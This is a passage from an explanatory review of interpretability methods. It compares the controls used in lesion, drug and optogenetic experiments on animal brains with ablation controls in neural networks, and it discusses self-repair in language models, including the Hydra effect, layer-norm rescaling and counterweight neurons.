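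Another approach is to prevent divergence during the search for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. If the patched activation is supposed to represent certain values of the variables, they find natural activations with those values and average them to get a target, *t*. The penalty grows as the patched activation *ĥ* moves away from the target or points in a different direction:

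$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - t \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\,t)$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of answers that changed as predicted. In a simulated task with ten classes, the researchers trained solely with a version of the penalty that covers only the directions DAS had identified. The earth mover's distance along the relevant directions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was above 99% with both.

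The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes that the search had not included. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on those classes was about 3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in divergence. The runs also differed in training objective, so this correlation doesn't prove that divergence caused the errors.

The penalty's target depends on the variables in the researcher's hypothesis, so a wrong hypothesis gives a wrong target. The target is also an average, and an average can itself be unnatural, as the average of class A in the small network shows.

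Other researchers leave the intervention as it is and flag suspicious results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, offers such a check for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It uses the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation **a**,

$$d(\mathbf{a}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

where **μ** is the mean of the natural activations and Σ describes how they vary together. A shift counts for more in a direction in which natural activations vary little. If a patched activation is far away, the software classifies the divergence as harmless when the effect on the score is small and as pernicious when it is large.

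This check is easy to add to any patching experiment, but its classification is crude. A small effect now may hide a dormant change, and a large effect may be the one the researcher was looking for. The check also can't detect an unnatural average, because the mean is by definition at distance 0. Nadaf calls the check "a partial mitigation, not a solution", and the paper's main experiments do not test it.

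Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream where possible. Signals can bypass an MLP block, but everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through the stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which respond to it, instead of relying only on the model's final answer.

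Grant and colleagues concede that they have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. Their penalty reduces both kinds, but a hidden pathway may stay active even when divergence is smaller. The version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions has so far worked only in simple simulated tasks. Until a better method exists, they advise researchers to report any divergence outside the null space and to repeat each intervention in a range of contexts.

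## How much of the damage comes from the disturbance rather than the loss?

Ablating a component removes the information in its output, but it also changes the input to later components, and either effect could impair the network. Lesions, drugs and light likewise do more than stop a brain area from working. Experimenters separate these effects with a control perturbation that repeats the disturbance without the loss they want to study. If the control does as much harm as the real intervention, the harm is not good evidence of what the part does.

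Each control rules out only the explanations that would apply to it equally:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | The anaesthetic or the opening of the skull caused the deficit | The lesion cut passing fibres or disturbed distant areas |
| Injection of salt solution | The needle or the volume of fluid caused it | The drug spread beyond the target |
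| Light in animals without opsins | Heat caused it, or the animal saw the light | Silencing the target disturbed areas downstream |
| Ablation of random components | Removing any components in that number would cause it | The chosen components have larger outputs or more sensitive positions |
| Size-matched null | Any change of that size at that place would cause it | The network is unusually sensitive to changes in that direction |

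### Surgery, injections and light

In a sham operation, the surgeon carries out the procedure without making the lesion, but the result depends on how much of the procedure the surgeon repeats. In *Delayed Effect of Craniotomy on Experimental Seizures in Rats* (2013), Forcelli, Kalikhman and Gale cut holes in the skulls of rats without piercing the membrane underneath, and later gave the rats a drug that causes seizures. At 3, 6 and 10 days after surgery, these rats had milder seizures than rats that had anaesthesia and surgery but kept their skulls intact. The size of the hole also made a difference. A researcher who destroyed brain tissue through such a hole and used rats with intact skulls as controls might have concluded that the tissue promotes seizures.

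*Disentangling the Effects of Craniotomy and Traumatic Brain Injury in Experimental Models* reviews studies that compared injured, sham-operated and unoperated animals. Sham surgery alone caused inflammation, local changes in neurons and temporary problems with movement and cognition, though these effects were generally milder and shorter-lived than those of the injury.

Injections can be easier to control for. In *Inhibition of the Deep and Intermediate Layers of the Superior Colliculus*, researchers silenced part of the midbrain in monkeys with muscimol. In some control sessions they injected the same volume of salt solution, and in others they followed the whole procedure without lowering a needle into the brain. The two controls gave nearly identical results (p = 0.50), with no sign that the needle or the fluid affected behaviour. But injecting salt solution can't show whether a drug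 leaked out of its target, so Otchy and colleagues also injected muscimol beside their target area.

Control experiments have shown that light alone can change neural activity, which experimenters could easily mistake for an effect of optogenetic manipulation. Weiler, Velez-Fort and Margrie (2024), in *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo*, shone laser light through a fibre into the cortex of mice without added opsins. The visual cortex on the other side of the brain responded strongly, even at 1 milliwatt. A dim lamp that made the mice's eyes less sensitive abolished the response to blue and yellow light, which suggests that their eyes were detecting the laser. With red light, the lamp worked only at low laser power. In *Effects of Optogenetic Suppression of Cortical Input on Primate Thalamic Neuronal Activity*, light also changed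 the firing of neurons in monkeys without added opsins, perhaps by heating the tissue.

*Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (Allen, Singer and Boyden, 2015) recommends giving control animals the same light and a virus that produces a fluorescent protein without an opsin. This controls for side effects of the virus as well as the light. A closer control would be a mutated opsin that folds normally but doesn't respond to light.

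None of these controls rules out acute off-target effects, because the target area keeps working in the control animals and still sends input to downstream areas. Ruling out such effects would require changing the area's output by the same amount without removing the information it carries. Researchers can't do this in a brain with drugs or light, but they can in a network.

### Removing random components

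The simplest control in a network is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. Replacing these units' activations with a mean lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so nearly three quarters of the damage did not depend on choosing the right units.

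Random ablations are less informative if the network is already doing as badly as it can. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied a small language model with 24 layers, six of which use ordinary attention and the rest a variant that needs less computation. The intact model averaged 0.476 on five benchmarks. Its average fell to 0.210 without the six attention layers and to 0.206 without six randomly chosen layers. But by then the model was at or below chance on some benchmarks and scored zero on another, so the scores could hardly have shown a difference.

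Borobia and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Removing the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. The team suggests that removing one type of layer can do less damage than removing arbitrary layers, but warns that the random trials varied greatly. One of the five trials removed the network's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged only 350, less than the 625 from removing attention, so the comparison depends on whether the random layers include the first one.

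### When an ablation damages the whole model

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, studied which weights make a language model's activations useful for predicting brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and fitted a linear model to predict each person's brain activity from the language model's activations. They then zeroed the 1% of the language model's weights that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity fell by about 60% across six language models.

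However, the same lesion raised the perplexity of one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 150,000. A model this badly damaged might predict brain activity poorly regardless of what the removed weights did.

As a control, Cui and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. This tests whether deleting that many weights anywhere would produce the same effect, but the random weights were not matched to the lesioned ones in magnitude or in how much their removal damaged the model overall. The researchers had scored each weight by multiplying its magnitude by how strongly the training loss depended on it, so the lesioned weights were probably larger than average and more important to the model as a whole. They acknowledge that the random control does not fully rule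 out a general collapse. Their lesions of language-specific weights are less open to this objection, because the models kept most of their overall function.

Two further controls have been proposed. One is to remove different percentages of the weights and see how the effects grow. A small lesion might make the model worse at predicting brain activity while it still handles language well. The other is to match lesions for overall performance. For example, the experimenter could remove enough random weights to raise perplexity to 20, and compare this with a smaller lesion of the important weights that also raises it to 20. If both lesions make the model equally worse at predicting brain activity, general damage would be enough to explain the decline.

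Performance matching could also hide a real effect. If the important weights perform a computation that supports both language modelling and the prediction of brain activity, a control lesion matched for language modelling may disrupt that computation too. Finding no difference between the lesions would then be ambiguous, though a difference would still be informative.

Researchers can also grade the damage by adding noise of varying strength. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), noise reproduced the naming errors of people with aphasia better than all-or-none removal did. Its results also varied less with the choice of units (a coefficient of variation of 5.3%, against 23.6% for setting units to zero). In optogenetics, the virus reaches a different share of the target cells in each animal, and Allen and colleagues suggest using this variation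 to plot a dose-response curve.

### The same disturbance with its channels shuffled

A more exact control matches the ablation in both size and location. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied this control to image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence, carrying a running state from one to the next. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each. Kousar and Zia ablated these blocks one at a time, using 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

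Mean ablation replaces a block's output *x* with its mean, which amounts to adding the perturbation

$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

to the residual stream. The shuffled null adds the same numbers in a different order, so they land in different channels (the separate numbers that make up the vector). If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version might be (0, 3, 2, −1). A second null leaves every number in its channel but flips some of the signs, giving for instance (−3, −1, 0, −2). All three vectors have the same length, but the nulls leave the block's own output in the stream and only add a disturbance to it. There was no need for a separate sham operation, because running the software without changing any activation gave the same predictions as the intact model.

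The content effect of a block *b* is the difference in damage between the real ablation and the null:

$$C_b = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(i) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(i)\right]$$

Each indicator is 1 if the network classifies image *i* correctly and 0 if it does not, and the null's indicator is an average over ten shuffles. A positive effect means that the real ablation did more damage. To check that the test can detect such effects, Kousar and Zia also ran it on two classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. These are some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy:

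| Network and block | Lost in mean ablation | Lost in shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, 5th | 1.132 | 1.295 | −0.163 |
| MambaVision-T, 12th | 0.232 | 0.042 | +0.190 |
| Swin-T, 4th | 1.924 | 0.917 | +1.007 |
| Swin-T, 12th | 0.806 | 2.056 | −1.250 |
| DeiT-Small, 1st | 1.356 | 10.105 | −8.749 |
| DeiT-Small, 2nd | 9.658 | 5.436 | +4.222 |

Ablating the fifth block of MambaVision-T lowers accuracy more than ablating any other block, so researchers using a conventional analysis would call it the most important. But the shuffled perturbations did at least as much damage. Across all 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the 0.10-point margin the researchers had set before the main runs. Only the twelfth block had an individually significant content effect, compared with seven blocks in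 DeiT-Small and eight in Swin-T.

Where the disturbance enters seems to matter more. Perturbations of similar size relative to the residual stream caused drops of 0.58 points at the sixth block and 0.08 at the second. The sixth is an attention block and the second a Mamba block, but in each stage of MambaVision all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so the experiment can't show whether block type or position makes the difference.

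The result also depends on the measure. The real ablation and the null had significantly different effects on the log-probability of the correct class at almost every block. However, they lowered the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes by nearly the same amount, so Kousar and Zia attribute the difference to changes in the network's confidence.

### What equal damage means

Equal damage does not prove that the real ablation did harm only by disturbing the network. In the invented network used earlier to compare replacement values, the component outputs 10 + *s*, with *s* = ±1. Mean ablation replaces this output with 10, which removes *s* and changes the network's output by 1. Flipping the sign of the perturbation gives 10 + 2*s*, which also changes the network's output by 1, so the squared error is the same. Yet the damage from mean ablation comes entirely from the loss of *s*.

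A positive content effect is therefore good evidence that the direction of the removed signal matters, while an effect near zero means only that the damage can't show that it does. For MambaVision, an effect near zero undermines the usual ranking of blocks by importance, but it doesn't show that the blocks compute nothing useful.

The shuffled null may also do too much damage, because shuffling can move large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones. This probably happened in the first layer of DeiT-Small, where the null did more than seven times the damage of the real ablation. Flipping signs avoids this problem, and in MambaVision-T it gave almost the same average content effect (−0.005 points). But it is a weaker test, because about half the channels keep their original sign and so match the real ablation exactly.

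As a further check, Kousar and Zia used resample ablation, which replaces a block's output with its output for another image. This did more damage than mean ablation overall and ranked the blocks in almost the same order. They expected the extra damage because the outputs for two images differ by about √2 times as much as one image's output differs from the mean. But the false information from the other image could also explain the extra damage, so this check does not isolate the effect of the size of the change.

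### Small damage leaves little to explain

Kousar and Zia warn against concluding that MambaVision lacks the content effects found in other networks. Removing a block from MambaVision-T costs only 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a positive content effect of 1 point. They therefore also scale the effects by the damage:

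$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_b \max(0,\; C_b^2 - n_b)}{\sum_b D_b^2}$$

Here *D* is the accuracy lost in the real ablation and *n* is a correction for sampling noise. *R* is 0 if the null reproduces the damage at every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. It was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so the content effects in MambaVision-T are similar to those in Swin-T relative to the damage. The larger MambaVision-S and MambaVision-B scored 0.42 and 0.25, though the figure for MambaVision-B could be due to noise.

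The high *R* for DeiT-Small may overstate the importance of content. The formula squares each content effect, so a block counts toward *R* whether the real ablation or the null did more damage. The first layer contributes about three quarters of the sum in the numerator, and the shuffled null was probably too harsh there. Without that layer, *R* falls to about 0.46.

### Removing whole groups of blocks

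The blocks of MambaVision matter far more together than separately. The table gives the accuracy that MambaVision-T loses, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Six Mamba blocks | Six attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six single ablations | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| All six ablated together | 3.90 | 20.58 |
| All six perturbed, each with its own shuffle | 1.27 | 4.22 |
| All six perturbed, one shuffle per stage | 1.80 | 7.81 |

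Across the three sizes of MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations combined. The nulls show how much of this would follow from any set of disturbances of the same size. Giving each block its own shuffle makes the null's combined disturbance too small, because it removes the alignment between the blocks' perturbations. Two perturbations of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point the same way, but only about 1.41 if they are at right angles. Using one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserves the alignment.

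Even then, the joint null did only 1.4 to 2.5 times the summed damage of the single nulls. Ablating the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together did 12.8 points more damage than this null. This is strong evidence that the blocks' content matters, although removing one block at a time showed almost no sign of it. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Of the four pairs of attention blocks that interacted most strongly, only the fifth and sixth blocks caused significantly more damage when ablated together than aligned nulls would predict.

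The study is a preprint on image classification, with one trained copy of each model. Ablations and their nulls had nearly equal effects on clean images, but this changed when the researchers degraded the images. With random noise added, ablating the first Mamba block of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its null did, while at the fifth block the null lowered performance by 4.0 points more than the ablation did.

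### Random directions in language models

Controls in language models often show a much clearer difference, because researchers usually test a direction or feature chosen for its link to a particular behaviour. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested 72 altered prompts on which a model failed. Moving the model's activation halfway towards its activation on the unaltered prompt corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random changes of the same size corrected 2.8%, so the effect evidently did not come from the disturbance alone.

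*DV-Lens* (2026) applies a similar control to changes in a model's weights. The chosen changes succeeded in 30.8% of cases, compared with 3.1% for random changes of the same size. Each comparison used a single random draw, which is probably enough for an average over many settings but could give a misleading result for any one of them. In Swin-T, for example, Kousar and Zia found a content effect of 1.65 points for the first block with one shuffle, but 0.32 points with ten.

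A control can also seem well matched but disturb the network less than the ablation does. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from a model's activations in all 80 layers. A behaviour that the paper calls derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. Both directions were vectors of length 1, but the size of the disturbance from removing a direction depends on how large the activations' components are along it. Activations usually have only a very small component along a random direction, so the control may have been a much smaller disturbance.

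*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the control to the features under test by the amount removed, adding random features one by one until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) instead matches features by how often and how strongly they are active. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate at which a model corrected itself from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating matched random features gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not a significant change from the original 3.8%.

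A perturbation of the right size may still do too little damage if its direction is completely random. Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a network may respond little to changes in directions where activations rarely vary much. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than changes of the same size in completely random directions did. Most of this gap closed when the random directions followed the natural variation of the activations, and in layer 6 it almost disappeared.

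## What does it mean when removing a part does no harm?

If an experimenter removes a part and performance stays the same, the system may not have used that part. But another part may already have been doing the same work, so that either one was enough. Or another part may have taken over after the removal, in which case the system had relied on the lost part until then.

An invented system with two components, A and B, shows how to separate these explanations. The system gives the right answer if at least one component supplies it.

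| How the system works | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's output once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is idle and B supplies the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Unchanged |
| A and B both supply the answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Unchanged |
| A supplies the answer, and B does so only if A is missing | Right | Right | Wrong | B starts to supply the answer |

Removing part A may do no harm because A was idle, because A and B shared the work, or because B took over once A was gone. In all three cases, removing both parts causes failure. Removing B alone causes failure only if A was idle. The other two cases give the same result for every removal, so the experimenter can tell them apart only by measuring B's output before and after removing A.

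Compensation is any response of the remaining system that reduces the effect of a removal, and a takeover is one form of it. In brains, compensation may take time, so a deficit can appear and disappear before anyone tests for it.

### Eye movements after one lesion and after two

Bell and Bultitude describe an example from research on saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another. Both the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, connect directly to the brainstem circuits that prepare these movements. Electrically stimulating either area makes the eyes jump.

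Animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble with saccades, but animals that lose both have lasting trouble. The effect of the double lesion shows that either area plays a part in eye movements. A researcher who tested an animal with one lesion after it had recovered would find little wrong, and might wrongly conclude that the lost area plays no part.

These results led researchers to think that two pathways could each produce saccades without the other. If so, stimulating the frontal eye field should still move the eyes while the colliculus is inactive. In an experiment that Bell and Bultitude cite, researchers tested this by temporarily inactivating the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. In about half the cases, stimulating the frontal eye field no longer produced a saccade. In the rest it did, but where the eyes landed was abnormally variable.

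Bell and Bultitude conclude that one area can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after a delay in which the brain reorganises. The evidence fits this, but losing the usual input from the colliculus may instead have briefly disrupted the brainstem circuits, as happened to HVC when Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif. The frontal eye field would then have been able to produce saccades all along, and the delay would be the time the brainstem circuits needed to recover. The lidocaine experiment also measured saccades that the experimenters triggered, while the lesion studies tested whether animals could make saccades themselves.

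### Telling tones apart without the auditory cortex

Delay alone can't explain every difference between lesions and silencing. In the study of mouse hearing that Quintana and colleagues cite, O’Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, trained mice to lick a port on the left after a low tone and one on the right after a high tone. They used light to silence the auditory cortex in some mice, and an electric current to destroy much of it in others. The table shows the share of correct answers:

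| Intervention | Number of mice | Cortex intact and active | After or during the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light during the tone, on a random tenth of trials | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Light for four hours, then throughout the test | 5 | 93.4% | 76.6% |
| Lesion, with a test about four hours later | 5 | 96.3% | 95.7% |

The lesions alone would suggest that the auditory cortex plays no part in telling these tones apart. The mice whose auditory cortex was silenced show that an intact animal relies on it to some extent, though they still did much better than chance.

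To find out how quickly mice adjust, O'Sullivan and colleagues alternated blocks of 20 normal trials with blocks of 20 silenced trials in ten mice. Performance dropped by 12% on the first silenced trial. It had recovered substantially by the second, seconds later, but was still below normal at the end of the block. Blocks of 200 silenced trials, which lasted about 20 minutes, brought no further improvement.

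Recovery within seconds is probably too fast to be caused by the gradual change in firing thresholds that Otchy and colleagues proposed for the zebra finch. The mice may instead have switched to another source of information, or changed how they responded when they were unsure.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that injury may trigger rapid compensation that silencing does not. They also suggest that the brain may not use an alternative pathway as long as the cortex supplies some activity on which to base a choice. The second idea seems plausible because the pulsed light they used for long periods only halved the cortex's spontaneous activity, from 1.8 to 0.9 spikes per second. The rest of the brain may therefore have kept using a distorted signal from the cortex, whereas destroyed tissue sends none. In Li and Janson's terms for networks, the light may have caused spoofing as well as deletion.

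The comparison is also limited because the lesions destroyed only 57% of the auditory cortex on average, and the remaining tissue may have been enough for a task with two tones so far apart. Mice with larger lesions did not perform worse, but with only five mice this is weak evidence against that explanation.

### A normal song from an altered circuit

When behaviour recovers, the brain may not be working as it did before. In one experiment, researchers injected adult zebra finches with a virus that permanently stopped the inhibitory neurons in HVC from signalling to other cells. Within about ten days the birds' songs no longer resembled the originals, and they stayed degraded and variable for weeks. After 40 to 70 days the original song began to return, and by about day 70 it was very similar to what each bird had sung before the injection.

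The researchers recorded from four of the treated birds at around that time. Neurons in HVC were firing less than in control birds, and neurons in RA, the area that HVC drives, were firing more. Other measures of HVC's activity had returned to normal. The birds were resting in the dark, so activity during song may have been closer to normal than in these recordings.

A test of the song alone at day 70 would have found no deficit, although the loss of these neurons had severely disrupted the song for weeks. Three birds recovered their song even though the researchers had first destroyed LMAN, an area that young finches need for learning, so the birds did not simply learn it again the way young birds do.

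### Direct and total effects

An ablated network can't reorganise as a brain can after a lesion, because its weights don't change. Even so, ablating a component often does much less harm than its output would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair when later parts of the network compensate by changing their output during the same forward pass.

A component in a transformer can influence a token's logit in two ways. Its output is part of the final residual stream, so it accounts for part of every logit. It also changes what later components add to the stream.

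To measure the direct effect of an ablation, the experimenter replaces the component's activation but holds every later component at its original output. To measure the total effect, the experimenter lets the later components respond. Self-repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Suppose a head adds 2 points to the logit of the right answer. Ablating it while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.6 when later components can respond, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4 points, or 70% of the head's contribution.

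An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect of removing a component, so a small effect may mean that the component added little, or that it added a lot and later components made up for most of the loss.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as a named player's sport. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

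McGrath et al. expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew, while those of most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

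The late MLP layers also responded, but differently. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the leading token. When an attention layer that had raised this logit was ablated, they lowered it less.

In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most closely related to the direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation still had some effect.

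Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2-small, which contributed more to the IOI task after the main heads were ablated. They suspected that dropout was the cause, since it encourages redundancy. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still add to it in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so favor networks that can work without them.

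### Rescaling the residual stream

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. In one model, Pythia-1B, they ablated each head across a million tokens of the model's training data. They found self-repair in many heads there and in models from other families, but it was incomplete and very irregular. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

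Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention head or MLP block came after them. The cause was layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model computes the logits. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

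If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, the logit of the right token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

If the ablated head supplied 0.5 of a logit of 15, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, not just the part from the head.

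Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because self-repair varies so much that averages of it are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair itself. In either case, part of what looks like a response to damage is a side effect of arithmetic that the model performs on every input.

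### Losing a component and its opponent

Rushing and Nanda found a second mechanism in the MLP blocks, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the early component, the later one stops subtracting. The logit therefore falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference counts as self-repair.

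The ablation correctly shows that removing the early component changes the output by only 0.3, because the network was already cancelling most of that component's contribution. No other component has taken over its work. The table of A and B omits this explanation, in which the system uses the part but another part normally counteracts it.

A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. The last MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases tested, the one that contributed most to self-repair made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. However, the neurons that contribute most vary between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

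Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this kind is the general explanation of self-repair. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed the signal from these core neurons step by step, using their scale of doses, on which 1 is the natural activation and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured the contribution *E* of later neurons and other directions. Between −1 and 1, most followed a straight line:

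$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is the dose and γ is the strength with which the later direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning that it contributes more to the right verdict as the core contributes less. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive γ. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

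A backup that switches on only when the core's signal drops far enough would give a different curve, flat until that point and rising as the signal fell further. The straight lines are good evidence against such a switch on this task. But they don't by themselves show whether a part opposes the core or takes over for it, since a part that compensated in proportion to the missing signal would also give a straight line with a negative slope. The two can be told apart by the part's contribution at a dose of 1, in the intact model. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues present in most detail lowered the score of the right verdict there, as parts opposing the core would.

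Backup heads may work differently. In an experiment on the IOI task described in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, backup heads also began to copy the name when given the same residual stream that the main heads receive. It seems they can do the same job but normally don't, because the main heads have already done it by the time the signal reaches them. Rushing and Nanda connect this with the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that each layer updates a draft answer in the residual stream to improve it. They also give evidence against it as a general account. For example, induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

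*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another, backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, almost none of this suppression was left. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the ten heads to selected later heads, suppression weakened again, but the backup heads did not contribute more. Losing direct input therefore seems to explain the weaker suppression but not the backup heads' increased contribution.

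### How much depends on the ablation

Some self-repair comes from the experimenter's choice of replacement activation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M in three ways. Among the tokens for which the head mattered most, the divisor in layer normalisation shrank on 91% when they resampled the head's activation, 99% when they replaced it with the mean and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in the last layer, replacing the activation with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even where the head had been helping to predict it.

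They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation. Holding it fixed removes one source of self-repair, but later heads and neurons can still respond.

The amount of self-repair may also vary between studies because they use different doses. Under the straight-line law, a counterweight with γ = −0.7 contributes 0.7 more when the dose changes from 1 to 0, and 1.4 more when it changes from 1 to −1. Zero, mean and resample ablation each give different doses on different prompts, so they would produce different amounts of self-repair in the same network. The law doesn't hold for doses beyond −1, where the response levels off.

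On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures needn't conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal of one or two neurons for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. They also measured one kind of answer at a single token, while Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads across ordinary text.

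Self-repair doesn't disappear when the method changes, however. McGrath and colleagues found it with resampling, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the same later directions responded when they disturbed the models with a learned change to the weights instead of a swap. The method mainly affects how much self-repair occurs and how much of it is due to rescaling.

### Ablation is closer to silencing than to a healed lesion

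The mice partly adjusted within seconds, HVC took hours to days to recover from the loss of Nif, and the finches without working inhibitory neurons in HVC took two months or more. An ablated network can adjust only during the rest of its forward pass, and the thousandth run with a head removed gives the same result as the first on the same input. A model writing a long answer has slightly more opportunity to adjust, because it processes its own earlier words and may react to mistakes in them, but it carries none of this over to the next prompt.

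Ablating part of a neural network is most like the first trial on which an experimenter silences a brain area, because neither system has had a chance to learn to do without the part. A deficit may then reflect the suddenness of the loss, and if there is no deficit, slow reorganisation can't be the reason.

*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating claims about circuits, also points out that an ablated network never gets to recalibrate, so some of the damage may come from the lack of recalibration and not from the component being irreplaceable. It contrasts networks with lesioned brains, which it describes as unable to adapt, but the recoveries of monkeys, mice and finches show otherwise.

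To imitate recovery from a lesion, a researcher could hold one component of a network at a fixed value and train the rest further. Engineers do something similar when they prune a network and retrain what is left, which often restores much of the lost accuracy. For a lesion study, the researcher would also have to train the intact network for the same extra time, since the extra training alone might improve performance. The researcher could then compare the two networks to see which components had changed. Freezing some of the weights during retraining would show which parts the recovery depends on, much as destroying LMAN did in the finches.

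The objection that Slonina and colleagues raise about brains would also apply to such a recovery, because the original network may still have relied on the missing part. But unlike with an animal, the researcher can keep a copy of the original network and check what the component did there.

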